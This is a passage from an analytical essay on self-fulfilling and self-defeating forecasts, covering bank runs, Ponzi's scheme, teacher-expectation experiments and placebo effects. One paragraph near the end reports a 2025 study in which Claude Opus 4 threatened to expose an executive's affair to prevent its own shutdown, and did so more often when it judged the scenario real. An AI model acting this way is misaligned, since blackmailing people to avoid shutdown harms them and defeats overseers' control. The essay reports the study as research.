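It seems right to leave belief out of the definition. King and Mertens note that people can accept a prediction for a particular task without fully believing it. The police captain may have no opinion about whether the system's predictions are accurate, but still sends patrols to the north of the city because the system predicted crime there, and would have sent them south if it had predicted crime in the south. This response to the prediction's content can change the number of crimes officers record. Harel's definition would exclude it unless the captain also believed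 the prediction.

The people who pass on a forecast do not have to believe it either. Lowe retells a story from the *Arabian Nights* about a poor man who dreams that he will find a fortune in Cairo. He travels there, where thieves rob him and the authorities jail him. His jailer mocks him for trusting a dream, and says that he has often dreamed of buried treasure himself but is too wise to look for it. The poor man recognises his own courtyard from the jailer's description, goes home and digs up the treasure. The jailer did not believe his own dream, but by describing it he led someone who did believe it to the treasure. In the same way, a journalist who quotes a forecast to ridicule it may bring it to readers who take it seriously.

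### How little belief can be enough

Even where belief matters, a very weak belief can be enough. Biggs explains bank runs partly by the difference between two mistakes a depositor can make. Withdrawing money from a sound bank is a minor nuisance, while leaving it in a failing bank can mean losing everything.

Suppose a depositor has $10,000 in an uninsured account and would lose all of it if the bank failed. Withdrawing the money in time would cost $50 in lost interest and an afternoon's work. If *p* is the chance that the bank will fail, leaving the money there has an average cost of $10,000 × *p*. This equals $50 when

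*p* = 50 / 10,000 = 0.5%.

A depositor who cares only about average losses should withdraw the money if the chance of failure is higher than that. Even someone who is 99% sure the bank will survive should join the queue, because a 1% chance of losing $10,000 costs $100 on average. Most people would pay extra to avoid risking their savings, which lowers the threshold further.

The threshold depends on the cost of withdrawing and the size of the possible loss. A depositor with only $500 at stake should withdraw only if the chance of failure exceeds 10%. A depositor with $10,000 in the bank who expected to recover 60% of it after a failure would stand to lose $4,000, so the threshold would be 1.25%. Insurance that promptly repaid the whole deposit would leave depositors with no reason to withdraw.

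Asking people whether they believe a forecast can therefore be misleading. If a published warning raised every depositor's estimate of the chance that their bank would fail from 0.1% to 1%, nearly all would tell an interviewer that they expected the bank to survive, even though they would have good reason to withdraw their money.

Investing in a dubious scheme requires much stronger belief. In 1920 Charles Ponzi offered investors in Boston a 50% return in 45 days, supposedly by trading in international postal coupons, but he paid earlier investors with later investors' money. Someone who put in $100 would gain $50 if Ponzi paid and lose $100 if he did not, so investing was worthwhile on average only if the chance of payment was above two-thirds. Biggs argues that most of Ponzi's investors believed in the scheme. After Ponzi stopped taking deposits, he continued to repay investors who asked,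 but the great majority did not ask.

A degree of belief that is far more than enough to start a bank run can thus be far too weak to sustain a bubble. To judge whether an audience believes a forecast strongly enough to act, we need to know what people would lose by acting and what losses they might avoid.

### Beliefs about what other people believe

A depositor who trusts the bank can have reason to withdraw even if a run is unlikely. Suppose a newspaper misreads a bank's accounts and predicts that it will fail. A depositor who knows about the mistake, but sees a 10% chance that withdrawals by people who believe the story will exhaust the bank's cash, should still withdraw, since 10% is far above the 0.5% threshold.

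How a forecast is delivered can matter as much as how many people it reaches. If an analyst privately warns every depositor of a bank run, each may wonder whether anyone else has been warned. If the evening news carries the same warning to the same depositors, they know that the others have probably seen it, and that those others know the same about them, so they have more reason to expect a run.

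Expecting other people to believe a forecast can also make someone do the opposite of what it seems to recommend. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, from "hermits", who do the reverse. Bank depositors are trackers. Drivers choosing a route are hermits, because a road is more attractive when other drivers avoid it. If a driver hears a forecast of heavy traffic on the motorway and expects everyone else to believe it, the driver should take the motorway.

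Wheat growers are in much the same position as drivers. If a grower expects the neighbours to believe a forecast of a glut and plant less, that grower should plant more, because the price will be high. If many growers think this way, the forecast will have a smaller effect than you would expect from its credibility, and some of those who add to the glut will have planted wheat because they thought others believed the forecast.

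The outcome therefore depends on how many people believe a forecast. In the earlier example, growers responded to a published forecast of $4 a bushel by planting so little wheat that it sold for $6. If only half of them had believed the forecast, growers as a whole would have cut planting less, and the price might have been $5. Palacio-Vera notes that the degree of belief also matters in the model Grunberg and Modigliani used to study correct public prediction. To allow for the audience's reaction, a forecaster has to know how far suppliers will believe the forecast, which is difficult.

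### Why unfounded beliefs survive

Biggs gives three general reasons why people often fail to check a groundless forecast and reject it before it has much effect.

A mistaken belief can last long enough to have consequences when the person who holds it has power over the people it concerns, or when those people accept that person as an expert, because nobody corrects the mistake. A pupil whose teacher thinks he is bad at mathematics is in a poor position to argue, and may come to agree. At the extreme, interrogators who torture a prisoner until he admits to being a terrorist will never hear anything that contradicts their belief.

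Another is having to act quickly when one mistake would be worse than the other. The depositor could wait for the bank's next accounts, but if the rumour is true, the money may be gone by then. Police facing an unruly crowd may reason similarly. For them, attacking people who would have gone home peacefully may be a much less serious mistake than letting a violent crowd get out of control. In such cases, people can sensibly act on a belief they have had no time to check.

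Finally, somebody may gain from spreading the belief. Ponzi did, and so does a politician who provokes another country and then presents the response as unprovoked aggression. But Biggs shows that nobody has to be lying. Suppose several homeopaths sell equally ineffective remedies. The most enthusiastic ones inspire the most confidence in their patients, and that confidence makes the patients feel better. Over time these homeopaths prosper and the more cautious ones go out of business, leaving patients with practitioners who sincerely overrate their treatments. A market that rewards forecasters for sounding certain could work the same way.

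Levmore's forecasters gain credibility by investing their own money, since buying shares before predicting that they will rise is good evidence of sincerity. But owning the shares also gives forecasters a financial reason to make the prediction even if they don't believe it, because the shares will gain value if enough listeners trust the forecast and buy.

### How a track record builds on itself

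When a forecast makes itself true, the forecaster appears to have been right and becomes more credible. More people then act on the next forecast, which makes it more likely to come true. The sociologist Richard Henshel called this feedback a "prestige loop", and *Social Predictions, Institutional Design and Prestige Loops* (Aligica, 2009) presents it as the key concept in his work on social prediction.

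The loop can begin with luck. If 1,000 analysts each recommend one share a month by tossing a coin, and each recommendation has an even chance of beating the market, about 19 of them will be right at least ten times out of twelve in a year. When investors notice these records and follow the lucky analysts, their buying pushes up the price of whatever those analysts recommend next. The analysts may then keep beating the market for a while, although they know no more about shares than the other 981.

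Ponzi's scheme grew in a similar way, with cash payments in place of correct forecasts. According to Biggs, an agent had persuaded 17 people to invest by January 1920. These investors received the promised returns because more people invested after them, and they told their friends and families. "Each satisfied customer became a self-appointed salesman," Ponzi recalled. In July about 20,000 people invested.

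Self-defeating forecasts should have the opposite effect on a reputation. Suppose growers believe an economist's forecast of a glut, plant less wheat and so prevent it. The economist now seems to have been wrong, so the next year the growers ignore a similar forecast, and the glut arrives. That restores their trust in the economist, which makes the following year's forecast fail. The economist would be right only in years when the growers ignored the forecast, even if the analysis was equally good every time.

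## Checking whether believers can change the outcome

Almost everyone who reads a forecast of a solar eclipse believes it, but nobody can affect the eclipse. For belief in a forecast to affect the outcome, believers need a reason to act differently, the means to do so in time, and enough combined influence to change it.

### Reason, means and combined effect

One of Merton's examples of a self-fulfilling prophecy may fail because the belief didn't change how people acted. Merton argued that white Americans thought Black Americans were less intelligent, denied them a decent education and then treated the results as proof. Mississippi spent five times as much on the average white pupil as on the average Black pupil. Biggs suspects that the belief was mainly an excuse for hatred and fear. To test this, he imagines changing only white people's beliefs about intelligence. If they would still have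 refused to pay for equal schools, the belief made no difference, and the case isn't a self-fulfilling prophecy. Buck had also doubted whether self-fulfilling predictions were a good model of racial discrimination, according to Grünbaum's *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"*.

Whether believers can act on a forecast often depends on when they hear it. A grower who hears in February that there will be a glut of wheat can sow something else. By July the wheat is already planted, and the grower can do little except leave some of it unharvested.

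People can also gain new ways to change the outcome after they hear a forecast. Harel thinks the engineer in the asteroid story would have been very unlikely to invent the new technology without the physicist's warning. A warning 20 years ahead would leave far more time for invention than Harel's 100 days, so people would be more likely to make it false.

Whether believers can change the outcome depends on who they are as well as how many there are. Suppose a bank holds $100 million in deposits and can raise $30 million in cash quickly. Twenty companies have $3.5 million each in the bank, and 10,000 households own the remaining $30 million. If every household withdraws its savings, the bank has just enough cash to pay them, and it survives as long as the companies stay. But nine of the companies could close the bank on their own by withdrawing their combined $31.5 million.

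Large depositors seem to have mattered in the period when Merton set his parable. Biggs cites studies of American banks in the 1930s, including those in the Chicago panic of 1932. The studies found that the banks that failed already differed from the survivors. Solvent banks could survive a run because large depositors, who knew more about the banks' finances, kept confidence in them. Millingville's bank might therefore have had a better chance than Merton allowed.

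In financial markets, a very small group of believers can change the outcome. Economists who tested the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that share prices already reflect all relevant information, found that shares in small companies had returned more than shares in large ones. Some investors, including the hypothesis's own author, then bought shares in small companies, and later studies no longer found the difference. Biggs points out that this took only a tiny minority of investors, whereas a bank run needs many depositors. A few investors with enough money can keep buying until the shares are no longer cheap.

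### What decides the direction

The investors' purchases made it less true that small companies would give higher returns, and more true that prices reflect all relevant information. So to tell whether believers will make a claim more or less true, we need to know what they will do and how their actions affect that exact claim.

When an outcome depends on what many people do, a forecast about it usually implies something about how other people will behave. The forecast tends to fulfil itself if each person's best response is to do the same as the others, and to defeat itself if the best response is to do the opposite.

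Suppose a bank can repay 30% of its depositors at short notice. A forecast that 10% will withdraw their money gives the rest no reason to join them, so the bank survives. A forecast that 60% will withdraw gives everyone who believes it a reason to withdraw before the money runs out, and the bank fails. In both cases, depositors who believe the forecast help make it true.

Growers who believe a forecast about how many of them will plant wheat can make it false. Suppose a field of wheat earns $100 minus $1 for every 1% of growers who plant wheat, while a field of barley always earns $40. Growers who believe a forecast that 80% will plant wheat expect a wheat field to earn $20, so they plant barley, and far fewer than 80% plant wheat. If the forecast is 30%, those who believe it expect a wheat field to earn $70, so they plant wheat, and the share rises well above 30%.

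Sometimes people react because they care about the event, whatever others are doing. A forecast of disaster tends to defeat itself if people can prevent it, as in Harel's asteroid story. A forecast of something people want may encourage them to work for it. Biggs notes that Marxists who thought revolution was inevitable also thought they should bring it about. But the same belief could lead a less committed supporter to stay at home, since the revolution would happen anyway. To predict whether a forecast will make the event more or less likely, we need to know whether people think their efforts are still needed.

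### Biggs's three routes to fulfilment

Many self-fulfilling beliefs are about a particular person or group. It is harder to see why these come true, because the target has to end up behaving as the believer expects. Biggs describes three ways this can happen, which differ in how far the target accepts the belief.

**The target accepts the belief.** A pupil who agrees with a teacher's low opinion may decide that studying is pointless. The effect can also be involuntary. Patients who believe they have received morphine may feel less pain, and a pupil who expects to fail may become too anxious to do well. Researchers have found a chemical that strengthens the placebo response to pain treatment but has no effect when patients don't know they are receiving it.

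**The believer's actions change the target's incentives or opportunities.** This can happen even if the target rejects the belief or never hears of it. If police attack a crowd because they believe it is a violent mob, its members have a reason to fight back, even if none of them accept that description. If a teacher gives a pupil only easy work, the pupil will learn less, whatever the pupil thinks of the teacher's opinion. Biggs also describes a street gang whose members' bowling scores matched their rank when they played together, although some low-ranking members bowled very well alone. If a low-ranking member started to win, the others deliberately distracted him.

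**The target lives up or down to expectations.** In experiments in the Israeli army, researchers led instructors to believe that certain trainees were especially promising. These trainees felt that the instructors treated them better than they deserved, and they worked harder in return. Biggs finds it less clear why people would live down to low expectations instead of trying to disprove them. But some evidence suggests that they do, since people who think others mistrust them tend to behave less reliably.

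These routes matter when deciding whom to tell about a forecast. If a school predicts that a pupil will do badly, not telling the pupil may prevent discouragement, but it won't help if the teacher knows the prediction and sets easier work because of it.

### Comets, asteroids and snow leopards

Merton thought that self-fulfilling prophecies were "peculiar to human affairs". In support, he pointed out that predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. But this is only one example, and other forecasts about the natural world may be different.

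Harel distinguishes two easily confused claims. The first is that these effects occur only in the human and social sciences. The asteroid story is a counterexample, because the forecast comes from physics and fails when people react to it by changing the asteroid's path. The second claim is that the effects occur only where people are involved, and the asteroid story is consistent with that.

The story is invented, but this kind of intervention is possible. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. Halley's comet is tens of thousands of times heavier than Dimorphos, and nobody has a reason to move it. Merton's example therefore works partly because he chose Halley's comet.

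An archived article titled *Self-fulfilling prophecy* quotes a narrower version of Merton's claim, in which the pattern is absent from "the world of nature, untouched by human hands". The last four words do not appear in the 1948 essay. They make the claim much easier to defend, because an asteroid that people have deflected is no longer untouched.

Harel's real-world example, the snow leopard, is weaker than it looks because the IUCN's change of status partly corrected a mistake from 2008. ScienceAlert reports that the mistake was using the "effective population size", a genetic measure that is usually smaller than the number of adults. The species may never have met the criteria for Endangered.

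Harel's account has some support. Cave and Sheppard, in *The Snow Leopard's Shift from "Endangered" to "Vulnerable"*, interviewed Tom McCarthy, a member of the assessment team. Like the IUCN, McCarthy cited conservation work as a reason numbers were falling more slowly than experts had thought. But this doesn't show that the decline had slowed, because the earlier estimate may have been too pessimistic. It is hard to tell, since researchers had reliably surveyed less than 2% of the animal's range, according to the Snow Leopard Trust.

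The giant panda is a better example. The IUCN moved it from Endangered to Vulnerable in 2016, mainly because China had protected and restored the forests where it lives. This is good evidence that people can affect whether a forecast about a wild species comes true. We would still need to show that warnings of extinction led to this conservation work, although people would have had much less reason to do it if they had thought the panda was safe.

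### Grünbaum's missile

In 1956 Grünbaum offered a counterexample to Merton involving a machine instead of people. A computer predicts that a missile will miss its target if it stays on its present course, and sends this information to the missile as new instructions. The missile changes course and hits the target, so the original prediction fails. Grünbaum asked how this differed in principle from a forecast of a wheat glut that leads growers to change their plans.

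Buck replied in 1963 that the growers act on beliefs, unlike the missile, which acts on orders. If an official had ordered the growers to plant less wheat, they might have obeyed without any opinion about the harvest, and the case would not have involved a reflexive prediction in Buck's sense.

Grünbaum answered that he meant the missile as an objection to Merton's account, not Buck's. Buck concluded that he and Grünbaum were "engaged in a polite exercise of talking past each other". Harel agrees, because each man's definition had already settled the answer. Buck's conditions mention "social actors", which rules out missiles. In *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), the economist Grunberg returned to Grünbaum's example and complained that writers were using the term "reflexive prediction" for quite distinct phenomena.

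The dispute depends partly on what the computer predicted. The claim that the missile will miss if it stays on its present course is still true after the missile turns, but the unconditional claim that it will miss turns out to be false. The wheat forecast has the same ambiguity, since an economist who predicts a glut if growers keep to their plans is not wrong if they change them.

The answer also depends on how the missile uses the information. In Grünbaum's version, the computer calculates the correction and sends it to the missile as an order. Suppose instead the computer sends only the predicted size and direction of the miss, and the missile calculates its own correction. The missile would then be responding to the forecast's content, since a different predicted miss would lead to a different turn. This would make Buck's distinction between orders and beliefs much harder to apply.

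Ordinary machines can also act on forecasts. If a heating system receives a forecast that a building's pipes will freeze, it can switch itself on and prevent this, making the forecast false even if nobody in the building heard it. If we left the heating system out because it seems odd to say that it believes anything, we would wrongly conclude that the forecast couldn't affect whether the pipes froze.

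Merton could still point out that people built the missile and the heating system to respond in these ways, so the effects depend on people somewhere in their causal history. But nobody has to hear or believe the forecast for the effects to occur.

### Whether humans are the only agents

Harel keeps belief in the definition and concludes that, as far as we know, only humans react to beliefs to reach their goals. Harel sees no reason this must always be true, and lists animals, robots, aliens and advanced AI systems as possible exceptions.

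Animals seem to be an exception. When a vervet monkey sees a leopard, it gives a particular alarm call, and other vervets that hear it run into the trees, where they are safer. The call is closer to a warning about the present than to a forecast, but so was the rumour about Millingville's bank. If the monkeys expect an attack and flee to avoid it, they are acting on a belief to reach a goal. Popper once thought that the Oedipus effect distinguished the social sciences from the natural sciences, but he later wrote that in biology too, expectations often help to bring about what was expected.

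Harel is cautious about AI, noting that philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have agency. There is now evidence that AI systems can react to what they read about a coming event. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the AI company Anthropic gave models access to email at a fictional company. Claude Opus 4 read that an executive was going to shut it down at 5 p.m. that day and that he was having an affair. In 96% of runs, it tried to stop the shutdown by threatening to reveal the affair.

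In another version, the researchers asked the model to consider first whether the situation was real. It made the threat in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was a test. What a model writes may not match what it believes, if it believes anything. But the model's behaviour closely resembles what Harel attributes only to agents, since it tried to prevent an event it had read about, and did so far more often when it described the situation as real. The experiment did not test whether the threat would have worked. A system that could read email but not send it could not have made the threat.

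### A checklist for control

To judge whether an audience can change an outcome, we can ask who is able to act, by when, in which direction and with how much effect. Here are the answers for three forecasts:

| | Halley's comet will return in 2061 | The leading candidate will win next week | Shops will run out of flour this month |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can act?** | At most a few space agencies, with no reason to | Voters and campaigns | Shoppers, mills and importers |
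| **By when?** | Over several decades | Before the polls close | Shoppers today, suppliers within weeks |
| **In which direction?** | Neither | Either | Shoppers towards a shortage, suppliers away from one |
| **With how much effect?** | Almost none | Depends on the size of the lead | Depends on stocks and the speed of new supplies |

It is hard to predict which candidate an election forecast would help, because voters can react in opposite ways. Some may switch to the winning side, while some of the leader's supporters may not bother to vote. The size of the lead determines how large a reaction it would take to change the result. Suppose the leader would have won by 520,000 votes to 480,000 without the forecast. If nobody else reacted, about 7.7% of the leader's supporters would have to stay at home to produce a tie. With a lead of 502,000 to 498,000, only about 0.8% would have to do so.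 The same reaction to a forecast could therefore change the result of the second election but not the first.

Whether the flour shortage happens depends mainly on whether shoppers can empty the shelves before the mill can increase deliveries. Suppose a town's shops have 3,000 bags in stock, and each week they sell 1,000 bags and receive 1,000 more. After a newspaper predicts a shortage, shoppers start buying 2,500 bags a week. The stock falls by 1,500 bags a week and runs out after two weeks, so the forecast has fulfilled itself. If the mill can raise its deliveries to 2,500 bags a week after the first week, the stock stays at 1,500 bags and the shops never run out.

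Now suppose the mill is about to close for a month of repairs, so a shortage really is coming. At the usual rate of sales, the stock would last three weeks. If importers need two weeks to bring in flour, a private warning to them could prevent the shortage. If the newspaper published the same warning and shoppers again bought 2,500 bags a week, the shops would run out after about eight days, before any imported flour arrived.

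## How large self-fulfilling effects are when measured

Researchers have measured self-fulfilling effects most thoroughly in schools. In experiments, they give teachers a false belief about some pupils and test whether, and how far, the belief comes true as a result. Because the researchers supply the belief, these experiments don't show how often teachers hold false beliefs in ordinary life. Measuring that takes a different kind of study, and the two kinds give quite different impressions of how much self-fulfilling beliefs matter.

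### Rosenthal and Jacobson's experiment

In the best-known experiment, teachers received a random list of supposedly promising pupils, covering about a fifth of the school. Rosenthal and Jacobson ran it in 1965 at an American elementary school and described it in *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968). They told the teachers that the names came from a new test, which was really an ordinary IQ test, and they tested all the pupils again eight months later.

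The named pupils had gained 12.2 IQ points on average, and the others 8.4. The estimated effect of the teachers' expectations is the difference, 3.8 points. Someone who looked only at the named pupils would have made the effect seem three times as large. The results varied greatly by grade:

| Grade | Number of named pupils | Their average gain | Other pupils' average gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
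| 1 | 7 | 27.4 | 12.0 | +15.4 |
| 2 | 12 | 16.5 | 7.0 | +9.5 |
| 3 | 14 | 5.0 | 5.0 | About 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 5.6 | 2.2 | +3.4 |
| 5 | 9 | 17.4 | 17.5 | About 0 |
| 6 | 11 | 10.0 | 10.7 | −0.7 |

Most of the effect came from the 19 named pupils in the first two grades. Nearly half of them gained at least 20 points, compared with about a fifth of their classmates.

Some of the individual scores are hard to believe. Jussim (2007), in *Teacher Expectations*, names five pupils with such scores. One went from an IQ of 17 to 110, another from 18 to 122, and three from above 110 to above 200. Without these five pupils, the difference between the groups disappears.

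A child with a true IQ of 17 would be profoundly disabled, so a score of 17 more likely came from a child who barely attempted the test. *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ* (Raudenbush, 1984) describes a similar criticism that the psychologist Robert Thorndike made in 1968. Young children's scores on a written test depend heavily on whether they are willing to try the questions, so a teacher's encouragement might have raised their scores without making them more intelligent. The teachers also gave the final tests and could have coached the pupils they expected to do well. Encouragement or coaching of this kind would have fulfilled a prediction about test scores but not one about intelligence.

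Rosenthal and Judy Evans soon repeated the experiment in two middle-class schools and found no effect on overall IQ. On the reasoning part of the test, the named boys gained more than their classmates and the named girls gained less. The first school had shown the opposite pattern, with the named girls gaining 18 points more than other girls. Rosenthal and Jacobson reported this reversal in a footnote and said they had no ready explanation.

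### Teachers who already knew their pupils

Many researchers tried to produce the same effect, and about a third of them got statistically significant results. Jussim notes that critics thought this showed the effect was unreliable, while defenders replied that chance alone would have produced significant results only about 5% of the time. Both sides could be right if the effect is real but occurs only in some conditions.

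Raudenbush tested one such condition in a meta-analysis, which is a study that combines the results of earlier studies. It covered 18 experiments on pupils' IQ. The average effect was a standardized mean difference of 0.11, or less than two points on a typical IQ scale. But the effect was much larger when teachers had spent little time with their pupils before the researchers gave them the false information:

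| Time teachers had already spent with the pupils | Number of experiments | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.32 |
| 1 week | 3 | 0.26 |
| 2 weeks | 3 | 0.08 |
| More than 2 weeks | 8 | −0.04 |

An effect of 0.32 is about five IQ points. It also means, as Biggs puts it, that 63% of the named pupils would score above the median of the other pupils, compared with 50% if the teachers' beliefs had no effect.

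The obvious explanation is that teachers who had known a class for months had better evidence about the pupils than the researchers' list. After one of these experiments, 61% of the teachers said they hadn't expected the children on the list to improve. Some explained that they already knew what the children could do. Raudenbush suggests that people tend to dismiss information that conflicts with a settled belief, but also that teachers are good judges of ability and may have been right to reject a false report. A teacher who gets the report before meeting the class has no observations to compare it with, and may let it influence how they interpret the pupils' early work.

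What teachers already knew about their pupils could also explain why the effect varied across grades. Among the experiments where teachers had known their pupils for two weeks or less, the average effect was 0.31 in grades 1 and 2, close to zero in grades 3 to 6, and 0.25 in grade 7. Teachers in grades 3 to 6 might have known pupils by reputation before teaching them, but many seventh-graders had recently moved to a new school, where teachers had heard little about them. If younger children were just easier to influence, the effect should not have risen again in grade 7.

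The meta-analysis partly addresses Thorndike's criticisms. Among the same low-contact experiments, the effect was about as large when testers saw children individually (0.24) as when they tested them in groups (0.22). It was also present when the testers didn't know which pupils the researchers had named (0.21), although it was larger when they did (0.34). However, one experiment provided a better test of whether this knowledge matters by varying it at random, and the effect was clear only when the testers knew.

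The 0.32 figure may not be typical. It comes from only four experiments, and researchers who approached teachers early often worked harder to convince them. One researcher falsified pupils' past grades and previous teachers' ratings as well as their IQ scores. Larger experiments also tended to find smaller effects. One of Raudenbush's overall tests gave these more weight and showed no significant effect across all 18 experiments, although the effect in the low-contact experiments was still significant.

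### Why accurate expectations look self-fulfilling

In ordinary life, teachers base their expectations mainly on pupils' earlier work, and those expectations are usually accurate. *Investigating how the accuracy of teacher expectations of pupil performance relate to socioeconomic and genetic factors* used data on several thousand children in England. Teachers' expectations accounted for 78% of the variation in the children's national test results at age 11, and 85% at age 14.

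Teachers' expectations would closely match pupils' results if the expectations strongly influenced the results, but also if they had no influence and the teachers were good judges. To distinguish these explanations, researchers usually measure expectations early in the school year and achievement at the end. They then compare pupils with similar earlier results, backgrounds and motivation whose teachers expected different things of them.

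Suppose that when a teacher's expectation is one standard deviation higher, the pupil's final score is 0.6 standard deviations higher on average, but only 0.15 higher among pupils with the same earlier results and other characteristics. Three-quarters of the 0.6 difference then reflects what teachers already knew about their pupils, and the remaining quarter may be self-fulfilling.

Jussim reports real figures close to these. In most such studies, the relationship that remained after these adjustments was about 0.1 to 0.2. Accuracy explained about two-thirds to three-quarters of the link between expectations and achievement, and self-fulfilment explained the rest. Jussim and Harber had also concluded in their review, *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies* (2005), that expectations may predict results more because they are accurate than because they are self-fulfilling.

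The part that remains after adjusting for earlier marks could still partly reflect the teacher's accuracy. A teacher might notice in October that a pupil has started to work much harder, which last year's marks would not show. If that pupil does well in June, the adjusted estimate of the expectation's effect would include an improvement that the teacher had only observed.

Teachers' expectations can also affect the marks they give, whether or not the pupil has learned any more. Jussim found that expectations predicted grades better than they predicted scores on standardized tests, which teachers do not mark. The effect of expectations on learning, together with generous marking, accounted for about half of the link between expectations and grades.

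### Large effects for some pupils

Biggs summarizes data from Michigan schools in which teachers' expectations had modest effects on mathematics results overall, but much larger effects for poorer pupils and especially for Black pupils. For Black pupils, the standardized mean difference was 1.35, enough to raise a grade from C to B+ when a teacher's expectation rises from the lowest level to the highest.

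The 1.35 figure isn't directly comparable with Raudenbush's 0.32, because it compares very high expectations with very low ones instead of with ordinary ones. Few pupils would experience a change as large as the one in the Michigan calculation.

A large effect also does little damage if teachers rarely make the mistake that causes it. The Michigan teachers expected less on average of Black and poorer pupils, but these gaps matched gaps in the pupils' earlier results. Biggs therefore found no evidence that these teachers were biased against either group, though he doubts a study of Michigan classrooms in 1950 would have found the same. Early misjudgements also didn't seem to build up over a school career, since the effects of expectations shrank in later years.

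The accuracy of teachers' expectations seems to vary from place to place, however. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (Hill and Jones, 2021) cites British research in which teachers were more likely to underestimate Black pupils, even after the researchers allowed for earlier test scores and poverty. It also cites an American study in which teachers overestimated all students' chances of finishing college, but overestimated white students' chances more.

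Some teachers may do much more harm than the average suggests. *The powerful impact of teacher expectations* (Rubie-Davies and Hattie, 2025) reviews Elisha Babad's research on teachers who readily believed stereotypes about their students. The most biased of them had large negative effects on students' results. Jussim also reports stronger effects among dogmatic teachers, who are slow to correct a mistaken first impression. But he concludes that expectations that are too high generally help students more than expectations that are too low harm them.

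### Recent studies in schools

Hill and Jones had records of test scores and teachers' expectations for pupils throughout North Carolina. Each year, teachers rated every pupil's mastery of mathematics and reading on a four-level scale. Teachers gave these ratings just after the state tests but before seeing the results, so they might have rated a pupil highly because the pupil had learned a lot that year. Hill and Jones therefore could not simply compare ratings with scores.

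One study used ratings from other years to estimate how optimistic each teacher generally was, then tracked how the same pupil's scores changed as the pupil moved between more and less optimistic teachers. An expectation one level higher raised the pupil's score by about 0.07 standard deviations, but the gain generally didn't last into later years. As a check, the study also compared current scores with the optimism of the pupil's *future* teacher and found no relationship. The estimate still depends on optimistic teachers not being better in some other way.

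These results can help show how the size of an effect differs from its importance. Suppose teachers misjudge one pupil in five by one level, and each mistake moves that pupil's score by 0.07 standard deviations. The average change across all pupils is then only 0.014 standard deviations.

Other researchers have studied how teachers' expectations affect pupils. Gentrup, Lorenz and colleagues (2020), in *Self-fulfilling prophecies in the classroom*, studied 1,026 first-graders in Germany. Hill and Jones report that pupils whose teachers expected too much of them received more feedback about their performance, but the researchers could not confirm that this feedback explained the pupils' achievement. In an experiment described in *Correlations and comparisons of teacher expectations achievement motivation academic achievement and creativity*, researchers told some junior high school teachers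 that their students had high potential and told others that theirs had low potential. The researchers attributed 45% of the effect on achievement to changes in students' motivation.

In all these studies, teachers held the expectations and pupils might never have learned of them. A trial in Pakistan is closer to a public forecast, because the researchers told some pupils what their teachers expected. Asim, Jain and Khandelwal, in *Great Expectations?*, asked mathematics teachers what score they expected each pupil to reach after working hard. They emailed this figure to some pupils, reminded others of their previous score and sent nothing to the rest. The teachers didn't know which pupils had received which message, so the messages gave them no reason to treat pupils differently.

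Pupils who received their teacher's expectation scored 0.21 standard deviations higher in mathematics than those who received nothing. But reminding pupils of their previous score raised results by 0.18, a statistically indistinguishable effect. Much of the gain may therefore have come from getting a personal message rather than from the expectation in it. The content also seemed to matter somewhat, since pupils who received a more ambitious figure improved more, by 0.27. After 12 to 18 months the average effect was no longer significant, although pupils whose expected score was far above their earlier results still benefited.

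The teachers' figures were also closer to goals than to predictions. Teachers had to complete the sentence "I expect the student to work hard and improve", and about 70% of pupils took the message as a goal or encouragement. Pupils might respond quite differently to a statistical forecast of the same score.

### Larger effects in armies and workplaces

Experiments on adults have often found larger effects than those in schools. Biggs reports that a meta-analysis of the experiments with Israeli army instructors found a standardized mean difference of 0.86. At that size, about 80% of the trainees in the high-expectation group would score above the comparison group's average. *Ancient pygmalion joins contemporary management*, a meta-analysis of 17 studies of adults at work or in training, found an average difference of 1.13. The effects varied widely and were stronger in the military, among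 men, and for people others had expected little from.

This may be because instructors usually first meet trainees at the start of a course, like the teachers in Raudenbush's most successful experiments. They also control much of a trainee's day. These results show that a false belief can have a large effect when the person who holds it has little other information and a lot of power. But they don't show how often instructors misjudge trainees when no researcher has misled them.

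### Placebos and pain

In placebo research, the false belief affects the person who holds it. To measure the effect on pain, researchers compare patients who receive an inactive treatment with patients who receive nothing, since some pain goes away by itself. Biggs cites a meta-analysis of clinical trials that found a standardized mean difference of 0.27 between the two groups.

Patients in these clinical trials know they may be getting a placebo. In laboratory experiments where researchers told people they were receiving an effective painkiller, the difference was 0.85, about three times as large. These experiments differ from clinical trials in other ways, so stronger belief may not explain the whole gap. Still, we would expect such a gap if the effect depends on how firmly people believe in the treatment.

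Patients report their own pain, so they might exaggerate their relief to please the researchers. But researchers have sometimes measured physical changes as well, such as changes in facial inflammation after dental surgery.

In trials of antidepressants, patients on a placebo improved about 80% as much as those on the drug. That figure includes patients who would have recovered without any treatment, so only a comparison with untreated patients would show how much of the improvement came from belief.

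### Songs and banks

Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts tested a public signal instead of a private belief. In Biggs's account, visitors to a website could listen to songs and see how often others had downloaded each one. Partway through, the researchers secretly reversed the rankings for some visitors, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular. Songs that had done badly then attracted more downloads, and those that had done well attracted fewer.

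The false ranking had made itself partly true, but the very best songs gradually climbed back up because people who listened to them liked them. A prediction that a good song will be unpopular next week might therefore fulfil itself, while the same prediction about next year might fail.

American bank runs also show that it matters exactly what someone predicts. Before the federal government insured deposits, a bank that was short of cash could suspend withdrawals and later reopen. In studies of the panic of 1893, banks that suspended and reopened were financially indistinguishable from those that never suspended. This suggests that runs temporarily closed sound banks.

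Evidence from the 1920s is less direct. Only some states insured bank deposits, and Biggs cites an estimate that insurance halved the number of suspensions caused by runs. But runs caused only a small share of all suspensions. If they had caused 10 out of every 100, for example, insurance would have prevented five.

There is much less evidence that runs closed sound banks permanently, because the banks that failed in the 1930s already differed from the survivors. A rumour that a sound bank would close on Thursday could therefore make itself true, but the bank would probably reopen later.

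Historians can't repeat a panic without the rumours, so they usually check whether a bank's finances and the state of the economy were enough to explain its failure. If they weren't, a run becomes a plausible explanation. Historians using this method can wrongly blame a run when a bank failed because of bad loans missing from the records. They can also overlook a run that caused a weak bank to fail when it would otherwise have recovered.

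### Why experiments may understate the effect

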